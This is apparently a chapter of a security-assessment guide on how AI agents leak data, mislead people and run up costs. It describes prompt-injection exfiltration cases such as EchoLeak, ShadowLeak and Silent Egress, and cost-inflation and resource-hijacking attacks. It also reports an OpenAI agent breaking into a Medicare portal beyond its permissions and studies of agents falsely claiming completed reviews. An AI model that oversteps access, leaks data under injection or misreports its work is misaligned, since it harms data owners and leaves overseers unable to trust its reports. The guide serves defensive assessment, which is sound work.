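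In June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained data it did not have permission to read. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

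OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, got a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

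OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. This case didn't need an outside attacker either, only an ordinary research task, a web connection and a flaw in someone else's server. Neither this case nor the coding assistant's involved injected instructions, so a filter for them would have found nothing.

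The Medicare case also shows what the inventory can miss. An assessor could have listed the agent's access to websites, but what the agent could read there depended partly on how well other people had secured their servers. An owner can limit this by restricting which sites the agent may contact and reviewing its requests promptly. OpenAI's security team had documented the entry by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event, and the agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The Australian government has since planned a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

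### Why a web read is also a message

The travel firm's fetch tool sends each page's address to somebody else's server, which can record it with the time and the sender's network location. Addresses often contain more than a page's location, such as a customer's search terms at a shop or a code that shows who opened a newsletter.

The travel firm's assistant could therefore accidentally leak data just by looking something up. If it searches a hotel site for rooms near a clinic and includes the customer's name in the search, the site then has a record linking that customer to the clinic.

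An attacker can use web requests to steal private data. If injected text gets the agent to put the data in a web address on the attacker's server and request that address, the attacker can read the data in the server's log. The request delivers the data even if the returned page is blank, so a filter that examines only the returned page acts too late.

### The routes out

Web requests are one of several exits. The others depend on what the agent can write and on what happens to its answers.

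| Route | How data leaves | Who has to do something | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | In the request the agent sends | Nobody | The harness's log; the network log, if the request crosses the owner's network |
| Email or chat message | In the text or an attachment | Nobody, if the agent can send unaided | Sent mail, chat history |
| Shared document or record | The agent writes where an outsider can read | The outsider opens it later | Version history, sharing settings |
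| Automatically loaded image | The application that displays an answer requests the image | Nobody, once the answer is on screen | The saved answer, the application's network traffic |
| Link in an answer | The browser requests the linked address | The reader clicks | The saved answer, browser history |
| The answer itself | Somebody reads data they should not see | That person asks the agent | The conversation record |

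The last route is the agent's own answer, which requires no trick with addresses. If a hostile user persuades a support agent to look up another customer's order, the agent gives the order details directly to that user. The temporary worker who asked about the manager's salary used the same route.

Shared documents can also leak without anyone sending a message. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that a company called Glow found images from more than 300 organisations in public repositories, where they had ended up during AI-assisted code reviews. The images were exposed because the repositories were set to public. A list of approved sites would not have stopped this, because almost any company that uses a coding agent with GitHub has to let the agent contact GitHub.

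#### MITRE technique AML.T0086

To report such a leak in standard terms, an assessor can often use AML.T0086, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. MITRE defines it as using an agent's tools to send sensitive data to a place the adversary controls, such as an inbox, a document or a server. The data travels in the arguments of a tool call that looks like part of a legitimate action. The data can be emails, documents or customer records, and it can also be in an image or video that the agent generates.

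The technique can use a legitimate tool, which an injected instruction makes the agent misuse, or a tool that is itself malicious. A malicious tool can also change the inputs or destination of a legitimate one while the user works normally. If the legitimate tool sends email, for example, the log shows it sending a message the user asked for. An investigator who checked only the email tool's code would find nothing wrong, so the other tools available in that session need checking too.

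AML.T0086 covers less than the table does, because it is limited to tool calls. An image in an answer can leak data when an application displays it, without the agent calling a tool. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link the technique to any files, logs or traffic that defenders could monitor to detect it. An assessor can start with the arguments of every call to a tool that writes data or makes web requests, and compare them with what the agent read earlier in the session.

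### EchoLeak

The best-known example of data leaking through an answer is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in detail in *EchoLeak*, based largely on Aim's research.

Copilot could read whatever emails and files the employee using it could open. An attacker with no access to Copilot could still email the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot might retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then caused the model to put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The application tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer, and that request sent the data to the attacker.

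This is why the employee didn't have to click anything. They had to use Copilot, but they didn't have to open the email. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so someone who listed only its tools might have concluded that data could not get out. Microsoft filtered injected instructions, removed outside links from answers and restricted the sites from which images could load, but Aim's demonstration got past all three defences.

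Reddy and Gujral report that Aim disclosed the flaw privately and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and knew of no attack on a customer. It has also begun removing embedded images from outside content before Copilot uses it. Later patches reportedly let customers exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work, although Copilot may then miss information that the employee needs.

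According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both listed the flaw as one an attacker could exploit without an account or any action by the user.

Similar leaks had already occurred in tests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw a researcher found in the same Microsoft product in February 2024. A prompt injection sent by email made Copilot look up private mail and put its contents into a link. The attacker received the contents only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links at all, a blunt but dependable fix.

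Changes to how answers appear on screen don't help if the agent can make its own web requests. ShadowLeak, which a researcher reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's deep research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A malicious email could get the agent to collect private data from the inbox and send it out in a web request. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the monitoring software on company computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and the case is not evidence that attackers used it against anyone.

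### Silent Egress

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often a leak leaves any sign in the agent's answer. They worked at eBay but tested an assistant they had built themselves, and ran everything locally so no real data was at risk. The assistant could make web requests, and when a user mentioned a web address, it automatically fetched a preview of the page and added the title, description and text to the prompt.

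In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page. The researchers put injected instructions in one of four parts of the page and placed sensitive data directly in the prompt. A separate server recorded anything the assistant sent out. They tried 16 versions of the attack 30 times each, all with one small open model, qwen2.5:7b.

The assistant leaked data in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It sent nothing to the attacker's server in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked harmless. This implies that a check on the text shown to users would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks, though the researchers didn't describe running one.

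These results are strong evidence about where to look for leaks, but much weaker evidence about how often a current agent would leak. Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by giving the model minimal instructions and putting the secret in plain view. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. But in Microsoft's simulated market, injections that took over two small open models had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

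Lan and colleagues also compared defences by running one simple version of the attack 30 times against each. Without a defence, data got out every time. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 20 runs. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference by itself, but combined with the instruction it reduced the leaks to 17 runs. When ordinary code refused requests to addresses that weren't on an approved list, nothing got out, although the model tried to send data in all 30 runs.

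The zero follows from the design, because the attacker's address was clearly not on the list. The test shows that such a list works even when an injection has fully steered the model. It doesn't show how well a list would work if the attacker could use an approved site.

Two filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also let nothing through. These results are harder to interpret because the study recorded attempts in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other, although a filter on outgoing requests should not affect how often the model tries to make them. An owner can use such filters as an extra layer, but the study is weak evidence for relying on them.

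### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

Instructions to provide data can also come from a supplier that the agent's owner has good reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error responses addressed to AI agents. A developer had been using an agent for ordinary cloud queries for about an hour when many of them began to fail, and some returned 7,153 bytes of English text instead of an answer.

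The text contained a request for the agent to send back the computer's login name and network location, an email address, and the address of the project's code repository. The request also covered the agent's model, task, operating instructions, limits and tools. The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this. An attacker would find much of it useful, especially the list of tools.

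Alibaba Cloud said the responses were a security measure to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. The developer sent nothing, and The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had complied. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

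The developer's checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own service rather than a tampered tool, which fits the company's admission. The cause remains unclear. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the prompt with a single request, and another forum user could not reproduce it.

An owner who had classed the provider's responses as trusted would have had no defence except the model's judgement. Error messages rarely need 7,000 bytes, so a harness can reduce this risk by passing on only an error code and a short message when a query fails. A list of approved addresses would have stopped a reply only if the address in the prompt wasn't on it, and an owner who uses Alibaba Cloud would have to approve at least some of the provider's addresses.

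### Comparing the controls

An injected leak needs private data, untrusted content and a way out, so an owner who can't restrict one of them may still be able to restrict another. Three controls that run outside the model are worth comparing:

| Control | What it stops | What still gets out | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address allowlist | Requests to any server the owner hasn't approved | Data placed on approved sites that outsiders can read, or passed on by them | Open web research, and new suppliers until somebody adds them |
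| No automatic loading of outside images and previews | Leaks that occur when an application displays an answer | Tool calls, clicked links and the words of the answer | Photos, charts and link previews |
| Per-user database rules | Access to records that the requester may not see | Anything the requester may see | Reports across all customers, and jobs that run without a user |

Lan and colleagues warn that attackers may bypass an allowlist by taking over an approved site or finding one that redirects visitors elsewhere. The allowlist check should therefore apply to every address in a chain of redirects. The owner also has to check whether outsiders can read what the agent writes to each approved site. If they can, as on a public code repository, data can leak through the site even when nobody has attacked it.

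An allowlist is little trouble for a coding agent that needs only three package sites and one private repository. It would be less practical for the travel firm, whose staff constantly ask about hotels the firm has never used. The firm could instead let the assistant open only the exact addresses that the search engine returns. The model would then have much less opportunity to add customer data to a request, although the search terms would still reach the search engine.

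Asking a person to approve each request is less safe than it sounds. Lan and colleagues point out that users often can't tell a legitimate request from a malicious one presented as a technical check. Approval makes more sense for the occasional new site than for every page.

Automatic loading is usually the least disruptive of the three to switch off, since an employee who wants to see a hotel's photos can open its website. The owner has to switch it off everywhere the assistant's answers appear, including the travel firm's staff chat, which may fetch a preview of any link that somebody posts. An owner can't always make the change alone. In EchoLeak, Microsoft controlled both the assistant and how its answers loaded images, so customers depended on Microsoft's fix.

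Per-user rules reduce how much any one leak can contain. Suppose the travel firm has 20,000 customers and puts an assistant on its website that answers questions about bookings. With one shared login, a successful attack could reach all 20,000 records. With per-user rules, an attacker who signs in as a customer can reach only that customer's record. The rules help less with the office assistant if every employee may look up every customer, because the database will then allow every lookup.

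EchoLeak shows the limit of per-user permissions. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, but the attacker still got the data. Per-user permissions would have stopped the temporary worker from learning the manager's salary, but they would not stop an injected email from leaking the payroll file while the payroll manager was using the assistant.

They also cause trouble for jobs that no particular person starts, such as a nightly report on all bookings. Such a job can use a separate login that can read only the columns the report needs, which don't include passport numbers. This puts much less data at risk than the administrator's login that developers may be tempted to give it.

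Where a control sits matters as much as its type. Markovic notes that when an employee lets an AI tool read their email or files, the data usually passes directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network, so an allowlist on the office firewall can't block it. The permission also lasts until somebody revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, which store customer records.

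The travel firm therefore has to check where each request starts. Its code tool runs on the office server, so the firewall can restrict that tool's traffic. If an outside provider runs the web fetch tool, the firm has to set the allowlist in that provider's settings or choose a provider that offers one.

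## Responses that mislead people or trigger other programs

An answer can do harm even if it contains no private data. Suppose an employee asks the travel firm's assistant whether a hotel's pool is open in March. The assistant wrongly says yes, the employee tells a customer, and the customer books a family holiday. The reply was an outbound action because somebody acted on it, even though the log shows only a web search and a reply, and nothing in the firm's systems changed until the booking.

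A program can also act on an answer. If the firm displays the assistant's answers on its website, every visitor's browser interprets them as part of the page. The assessor should therefore list who reads the agent's answers and which programs process them.

### Planted falsehoods and harmful instructions

When an agent summarises a web page, the reader doesn't see clues that might have raised doubts, such as an unknown publisher or a clumsy layout. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often false pages lead to recommendations. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with real search results and six times with planted content replacing the first result or the first three. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

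| What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

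Overall, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models mostly ignored hidden instructions, but false evidence contains none to ignore, so a filter that looks for injected instructions is unlikely to catch it.

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 77% with three apparently independent sources. Repeating a single source made little difference. An agent should therefore check whether sources are really independent before treating their agreement as confirmation. Telling the model to scrutinise its sources was not enough protection, though it reduced the overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

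These rates apply only when the attacker has already got the pages into the top search results, so they overstate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. They may also miss subtler effects. When sources that cited one another did not produce a recommendation, they still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim 15% of the time.

The same team tested advice on installing add-ons for AI agents, where following a bad answer means running a stranger's software. With three planted sources, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented OpenClaw add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In a wider test of three families of add-ons, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. But Claude also rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as a legitimate option in eight of ten cases when the search results were genuine.

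A link to a fake sign-in page can do similar damage. An employee who would distrust the link in a stranger's email may click it if it comes from the firm's own assistant. The harness can reduce these risks by making links clickable only if they lead to approved sites, and by withholding install commands for software nobody has checked.

### Biased recommendations

A recommendation can be bad even if every statement in it is true. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested how models choose when an option comes with an irrelevant sign of authority or popularity. Mentioning a prestigious affiliation reduced accuracy by up to 32.5% (for Gemini 3 Pro). Sales claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced it by 18.5% to 24.5% across the models tested. Sellers can openly add such claims to their own product pages.

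Some companies try to influence an assistant's recommendations before anyone asks for one. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies intended to give the assistant a lasting preference. Many were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

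All 31 were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools for making such buttons were marketed as a way to get cited by AI assistants. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

The delay makes this kind of bias hard to notice. An employee at the travel firm might click a button on a hotel-booking site in March, then ask the assistant to recommend a booking site in May, with no reason to connect the two. If an assistant has memory, the assessor should read what it has saved and check where each preference came from. Microsoft also suggests searching email and chat for links that point to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

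### False reports that a task is done

Suppose the travel firm asks its assistant to check 40 supplier contracts for changes to the cancellation terms. The assistant reports that it reviewed them all and found no changes, but it never opened six of them. The employee who reads the report has no reason to check those six.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, five document or code review jobs. Each job's files were short enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

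The agent left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the unread files in 213, and admitted to them in 152. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that read something from every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

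No attacker was involved, and nobody had told the agents to hide anything. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they did not test this. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led them to read more files. But when reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, left this out.

The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, so the rates don't apply to every task. Other research suggests that the problem isn't limited to reviewing files. In a test using personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal when they have finished reported success in 75.8% of their failures.

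That study also asked other models to detect false claims of success. Even with a full description of the correct task, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better check uses the harness's log of tool calls instead of the agent's wording. Ordinary code can use this log to attach a list of which files were opened and which weren't. For the 40 contracts, the employee would see six listed as unopened. The list wouldn't show whether the assistant read each opened file to the end or understood it.

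### When a program runs or displays the answer

Software often passes a model's text straight to another program. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers cases where nobody checks or cleans the text first. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the text, and so gains indirect access to whatever program receives it. Carelessly written tools have the same flaws, but here the dangerous text can be in an ordinary answer.

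Web pages use short codes called tags to format text, for example to make it bold. Suppose a customer types the bold tag into the notes field of a booking, and the assistant quotes the note in a summary on the firm's internal web page. If the words after the tag appear in bold when an employee opens the page, the employee's browser has treated the customer's text as part of the page's code. Bold text is harmless, but the browser might also run a script that a customer put in a note.

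| Where the text goes | Harmless sign of a flaw | What an attacker might gain | Standard remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A customer's tag turns words bold | Code that runs in the reader's browser | Encode the text so that the browser displays tags as ordinary characters |
| Database query | The name O'Brien causes an error, because the apostrophe ends the text early | Access to records, or the power to change them | A parameterised query |
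| Command line | A file name with a space is taken for two names | Programs of their choice running on the server | Pass each value separately, and never run the answer itself |

The general rule is to check the model's output as if any other user had typed it, as with the values it passes to a tool. These remedies work even when nobody has noticed an attack, because they handle all text the same way. Some chat windows format text on purpose, so bold type alone doesn't prove a flaw. The assessor should find out which other codes the window accepts.

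The remedies can't fully protect a feature that is meant to run what the model writes. OWASP describes a chat tool that turns requests into database queries, and a user who asks it to delete every table. Encoding won't help because the resulting query is valid, but a read-only database login would prevent the deletion. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against ever running a model's output automatically, and recommends human approval for scripts and database updates.

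Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of the OWASP list extends the entry to terminals, where certain character codes control the display, and to applications that automatically load external images. Assessors who need a standard reference can use *CWE-1426*, the entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses that covers poorly checked AI output. MITRE asks them to look first for an older, more specific cause, such as command injection, which usually has a known fix.

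### OWASP's entries on misinformation and trust

OWASP covers misleading answers in two of its lists. The list for language-model applications includes "Misinformation", which is false or misleading content that seems credible. The list for agents includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which people approve something harmful because they trust the agent.

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* attributes much misinformation to hallucination, where a model produces plausible but invented content. It treats overreliance, or trusting an answer without checking it, as a related problem that makes the damage worse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 definition also includes false output that influences an automated workflow or another agent's action, which can do harm even if no person reads it.

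Trust exploitation always involves a person, but an agent can persuade an employee to type in a password, for example, without saying anything untrue. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* describes a finance assistant that reads a fraudulent invoice and recommends paying it urgently. A manager finds the explanation convincing and approves the transfer without checking the bank details. Because the manager took the final step, the log may show an ordinary human decision.

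This example fits both entries, but they call for different controls. For misinformation, the owner can require the agent to base its answers on current, authoritative sources. For trust exploitation, the approval screen should show facts that don't come from the model, such as a warning that the bank account has changed since the last payment. The log should also record the agent's recommendation with the manager's approval, so an investigator can see what the agent told the manager.

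### Who is responsible for a chatbot's statements

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's actual policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

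Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

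The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but this didn't help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. An owner therefore shouldn't count on a link to the official terms to make up for a wrong answer.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, but calls it a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In an email to colleagues (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), the law scholar Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar disputes. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear, well-documented disclaimer would work. It also doesn't address whether a chatbot's owner could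 recover the loss from the supplier.

By late 2026, the question extended beyond what chatbots tell customers to what agents do with customers' money, as in California's inquiry into bank terms. In either kind of dispute, the owner needs a record of what the agent told the customer, who may have kept one too, as Moffatt did with a screenshot.

### Is a wrong answer a security problem?

One can reasonably object to including wrong answers in a security assessment. Every model makes mistakes, and a security team has no special skill in judging whether a hotel pool is open in March. If the team recorded every error as a vulnerability, it would have less time to investigate data theft and fraudulent payments. Neither Moffatt's case nor the false reports of completed reviews involved an attacker.

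But an attacker can produce the same kind of wrong answer on purpose, and the person reading it can't tell the difference. The pages Chen and colleagues planted led models to make recommendations that looked ordinary. The models also overrated the credibility of these manipulated answers. On consumer technology questions, they gave their own answers an average score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model given no information about the attack gave them 0.30.

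An attacker can also exploit a mistake they didn't cause. In an example from OWASP, coding assistants keep recommending a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker publishes malware under its name.

The distinction is still useful for testing. A quality test measures how often the assistant is wrong on ordinary questions, while a security test measures what an outsider can make it say and what would happen next. An assistant could score 99% on the quality test and still recommend whichever hotel had planted three flattering pages.

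After an incident, it also matters whether a wrong answer came from a mistake or an attack. If the assistant quoted an old price because the price list was out of date, the firm can correct the list. If the price came from a page an attacker planted, the firm also has to find out which other answers used that page and who acted on them. Some controls work in both cases. For example, the harness can insert the wording for prices and refund rules directly from the firm's records, so the model doesn't have to write it.

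## Running up costs and using the owner's resources

An agent can give a good answer and still cost its owner far too much. Suppose a stranger emails the travel firm's bookings address, and the assistant makes 200 tool calls before it replies. The firm pays for all 200, even if five would have been enough. Another stranger might ask the assistant to translate a novel and get the translation at the firm's expense.

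The 200 calls are waste, which benefits an attacker only by hurting the owner, through the bill or an outage. When the harm is the bill, security specialists call this denial of wallet. The novel is resource hijacking, in which an attacker gets the agent to use its owner's resources without obtaining them. A spending cap works well against waste, because the attacker needs the cost to be large, but poorly against hijacking, because the attacker may want a job that costs only three dollars.

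OWASP covers waste under "unbounded consumption", the use of computing or paid services without an effective limit. The entry also covers attackers who query a model often enough to build a copy of it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the entry rose in the 2026 list because of the resources and costs needed to deal with it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call running up an agent's costs "Denial of Cash" and propose measuring the agent's "Cost-Exploit Susceptibility" from its logs.

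### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

The provider charges for the whole prompt on every pass of the agent loop. Suppose the first step sends c tokens and each step adds d more. A run of N steps then sends this many input tokens in total:

Nc + dN(N − 1)/2

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula. The first part of the formula grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second part grows roughly with the square of that number, because the owner pays for each result again at every later step.

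The table below assumes that the prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 3,000 tokens per step, and that input tokens cost $5 per million.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost of the run | Cost of the last step | Cost of the run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 970,000 | $4.85 | $0.39 | $0.83 |
| 40 | 3,140,000 | $15.70 | $0.69 | $2.19 |
| 200 | 63,700,000 | $318.50 | $3.09 | $34.63 |

Running ten times as many steps costs about 66 times as much. The formula leaves out the model's output, tool fees and purchases made through the tools, so the real bill would be higher.

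With caching, the provider keeps the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less when the harness sends it again. The last column assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, but discounts vary, so an assessor should use the provider's figures. Caching makes the 200-step run much cheaper, but that run still costs about 42 times as much as the 20-step run. The saving also depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, that share ranged from about 14% to 43%, depending partly on which version of the test ran first.

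The same researchers observed the repeated charging directly in a small test. They added 400 tokens of padding to the first result of a document search, and each of the next three model calls was about 400 tokens longer. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent still found the right document each time. The test had only two sessions per condition, so it shows how the cost builds up but not how large it usually gets.

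An owner can reduce the growth by having the harness shorten old results. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with each of two providers. Keeping every result in full raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or summarising old results. Deletion broke most of the tasks that depended on earlier results, and agents completed only 2 of 12 with each provider. With short summaries written by ordinary code, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Summaries seem the better choice, although they can also lose something important, as happened with Yue's instruction not to delete her email.

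### Prolonged tool chains

A supplier whose tool an agent already uses can make the agent's runs much longer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using a malicious MCP server and six models. The models produced up to 658 times as much text per request as usual, and more than 60,000 tokens in most settings. Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. Other jobs on the same hardware ran at about half their normal speed, so the attack can also affect people who never used the tool.

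The agents still completed the user's task in 76% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the set of tasks, so an owner who checked only the answers would have noticed nothing. Monitors that look for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the runs, because nothing in the text was dangerous.

The factor of 658 comes from a model that normally needed 87 tokens and produced 57,255 under attack. The smallest increase was 65-fold. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost about $1.43, so a single request does little financial harm. The danger is that this happens on every request for weeks. Zhou and colleagues used an emulator with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool, so the figures may differ for a working agent.

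Later research suggests that the problem persists with newer models. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examines software companies that charge customers a flat subscription but pay for their agents' model calls. A malicious customer can make such a company lose money on every task. The attack multiplied API requests by up to 94 while the original task still passed its checks. In one case, an agent that normally made 5 calls made 200 in all three repetitions and stopped only because it had used up its allowance. The researchers ran the attack on selected tasks, so these figures don't show how large the effect typically is.

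An assessor should also convert Zhang and colleagues' attack figures into money. Across 243 runs, the largest total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call, but the most expensive attack cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal run. Since a large multiple of a tiny cost may still be small, an assessor should ask for the cost per run and the number of runs an outsider can start.

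### Runaway bills without an attacker

Agents have run up larger bills by accident. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). A financial company was using an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

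At that rate, the company was losing more than $800 a minute. A person checking spending every hour would have noticed too late, but a rule that stopped the agent after, say, five failed attempts at the same record would have limited the cost to a small fraction of the actual bill.

An agent can also spend money on things other than model calls. In May 2026, an agent asked to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network, set up oversized AWS servers and ran up $6,531 in 24 hours (Wiggers, *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*). According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. A limit on tokens would not have helped, because most of the cost did not come from model calls.

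### Using a resource without obtaining it

Criminals already trade in other people's access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who steal cloud and model credentials and leave their victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The charges have exceeded $100,000 a day, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026). An owner can make credentials harder to steal by keeping keys where the agent can't read them, but this doesn't protect against an attacker who asks the agent to use the keys for them.

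*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such requests called ResourceHijackBench. It has 900 prompts, three for each of 300 scenarios, and covers six types of resource. For example, a stranger might get an agent to train the stranger's own model on a company's graphics processors. The test ran in simulated environments that recorded what the agent did, because agents sometimes say they have finished a job they never started.

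The table gives the success rates for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the personal assistant agent OpenClaw. The last column shows the rates with ResGate, a defence that the same researchers designed.

| Type of resource | Examples | Success without a defence | Success with ResGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Graphics processors, servers, storage | 76.9% | 12.7% |
| Condition | API keys, permissions | 92.0% | 32.7% |
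| Energy | Model quotas, cloud budgets, running time | 93.9% | 19.3% |
| Social and symbolic | Official accounts, a maintainer's identity | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| Knowledge | Private code, internal documents | 87.3% | 58.7% |
| Interaction | Company email, team chat, approval workflows | 68.9% | 12.0% |
| All | | 84.1% | 23.6% |

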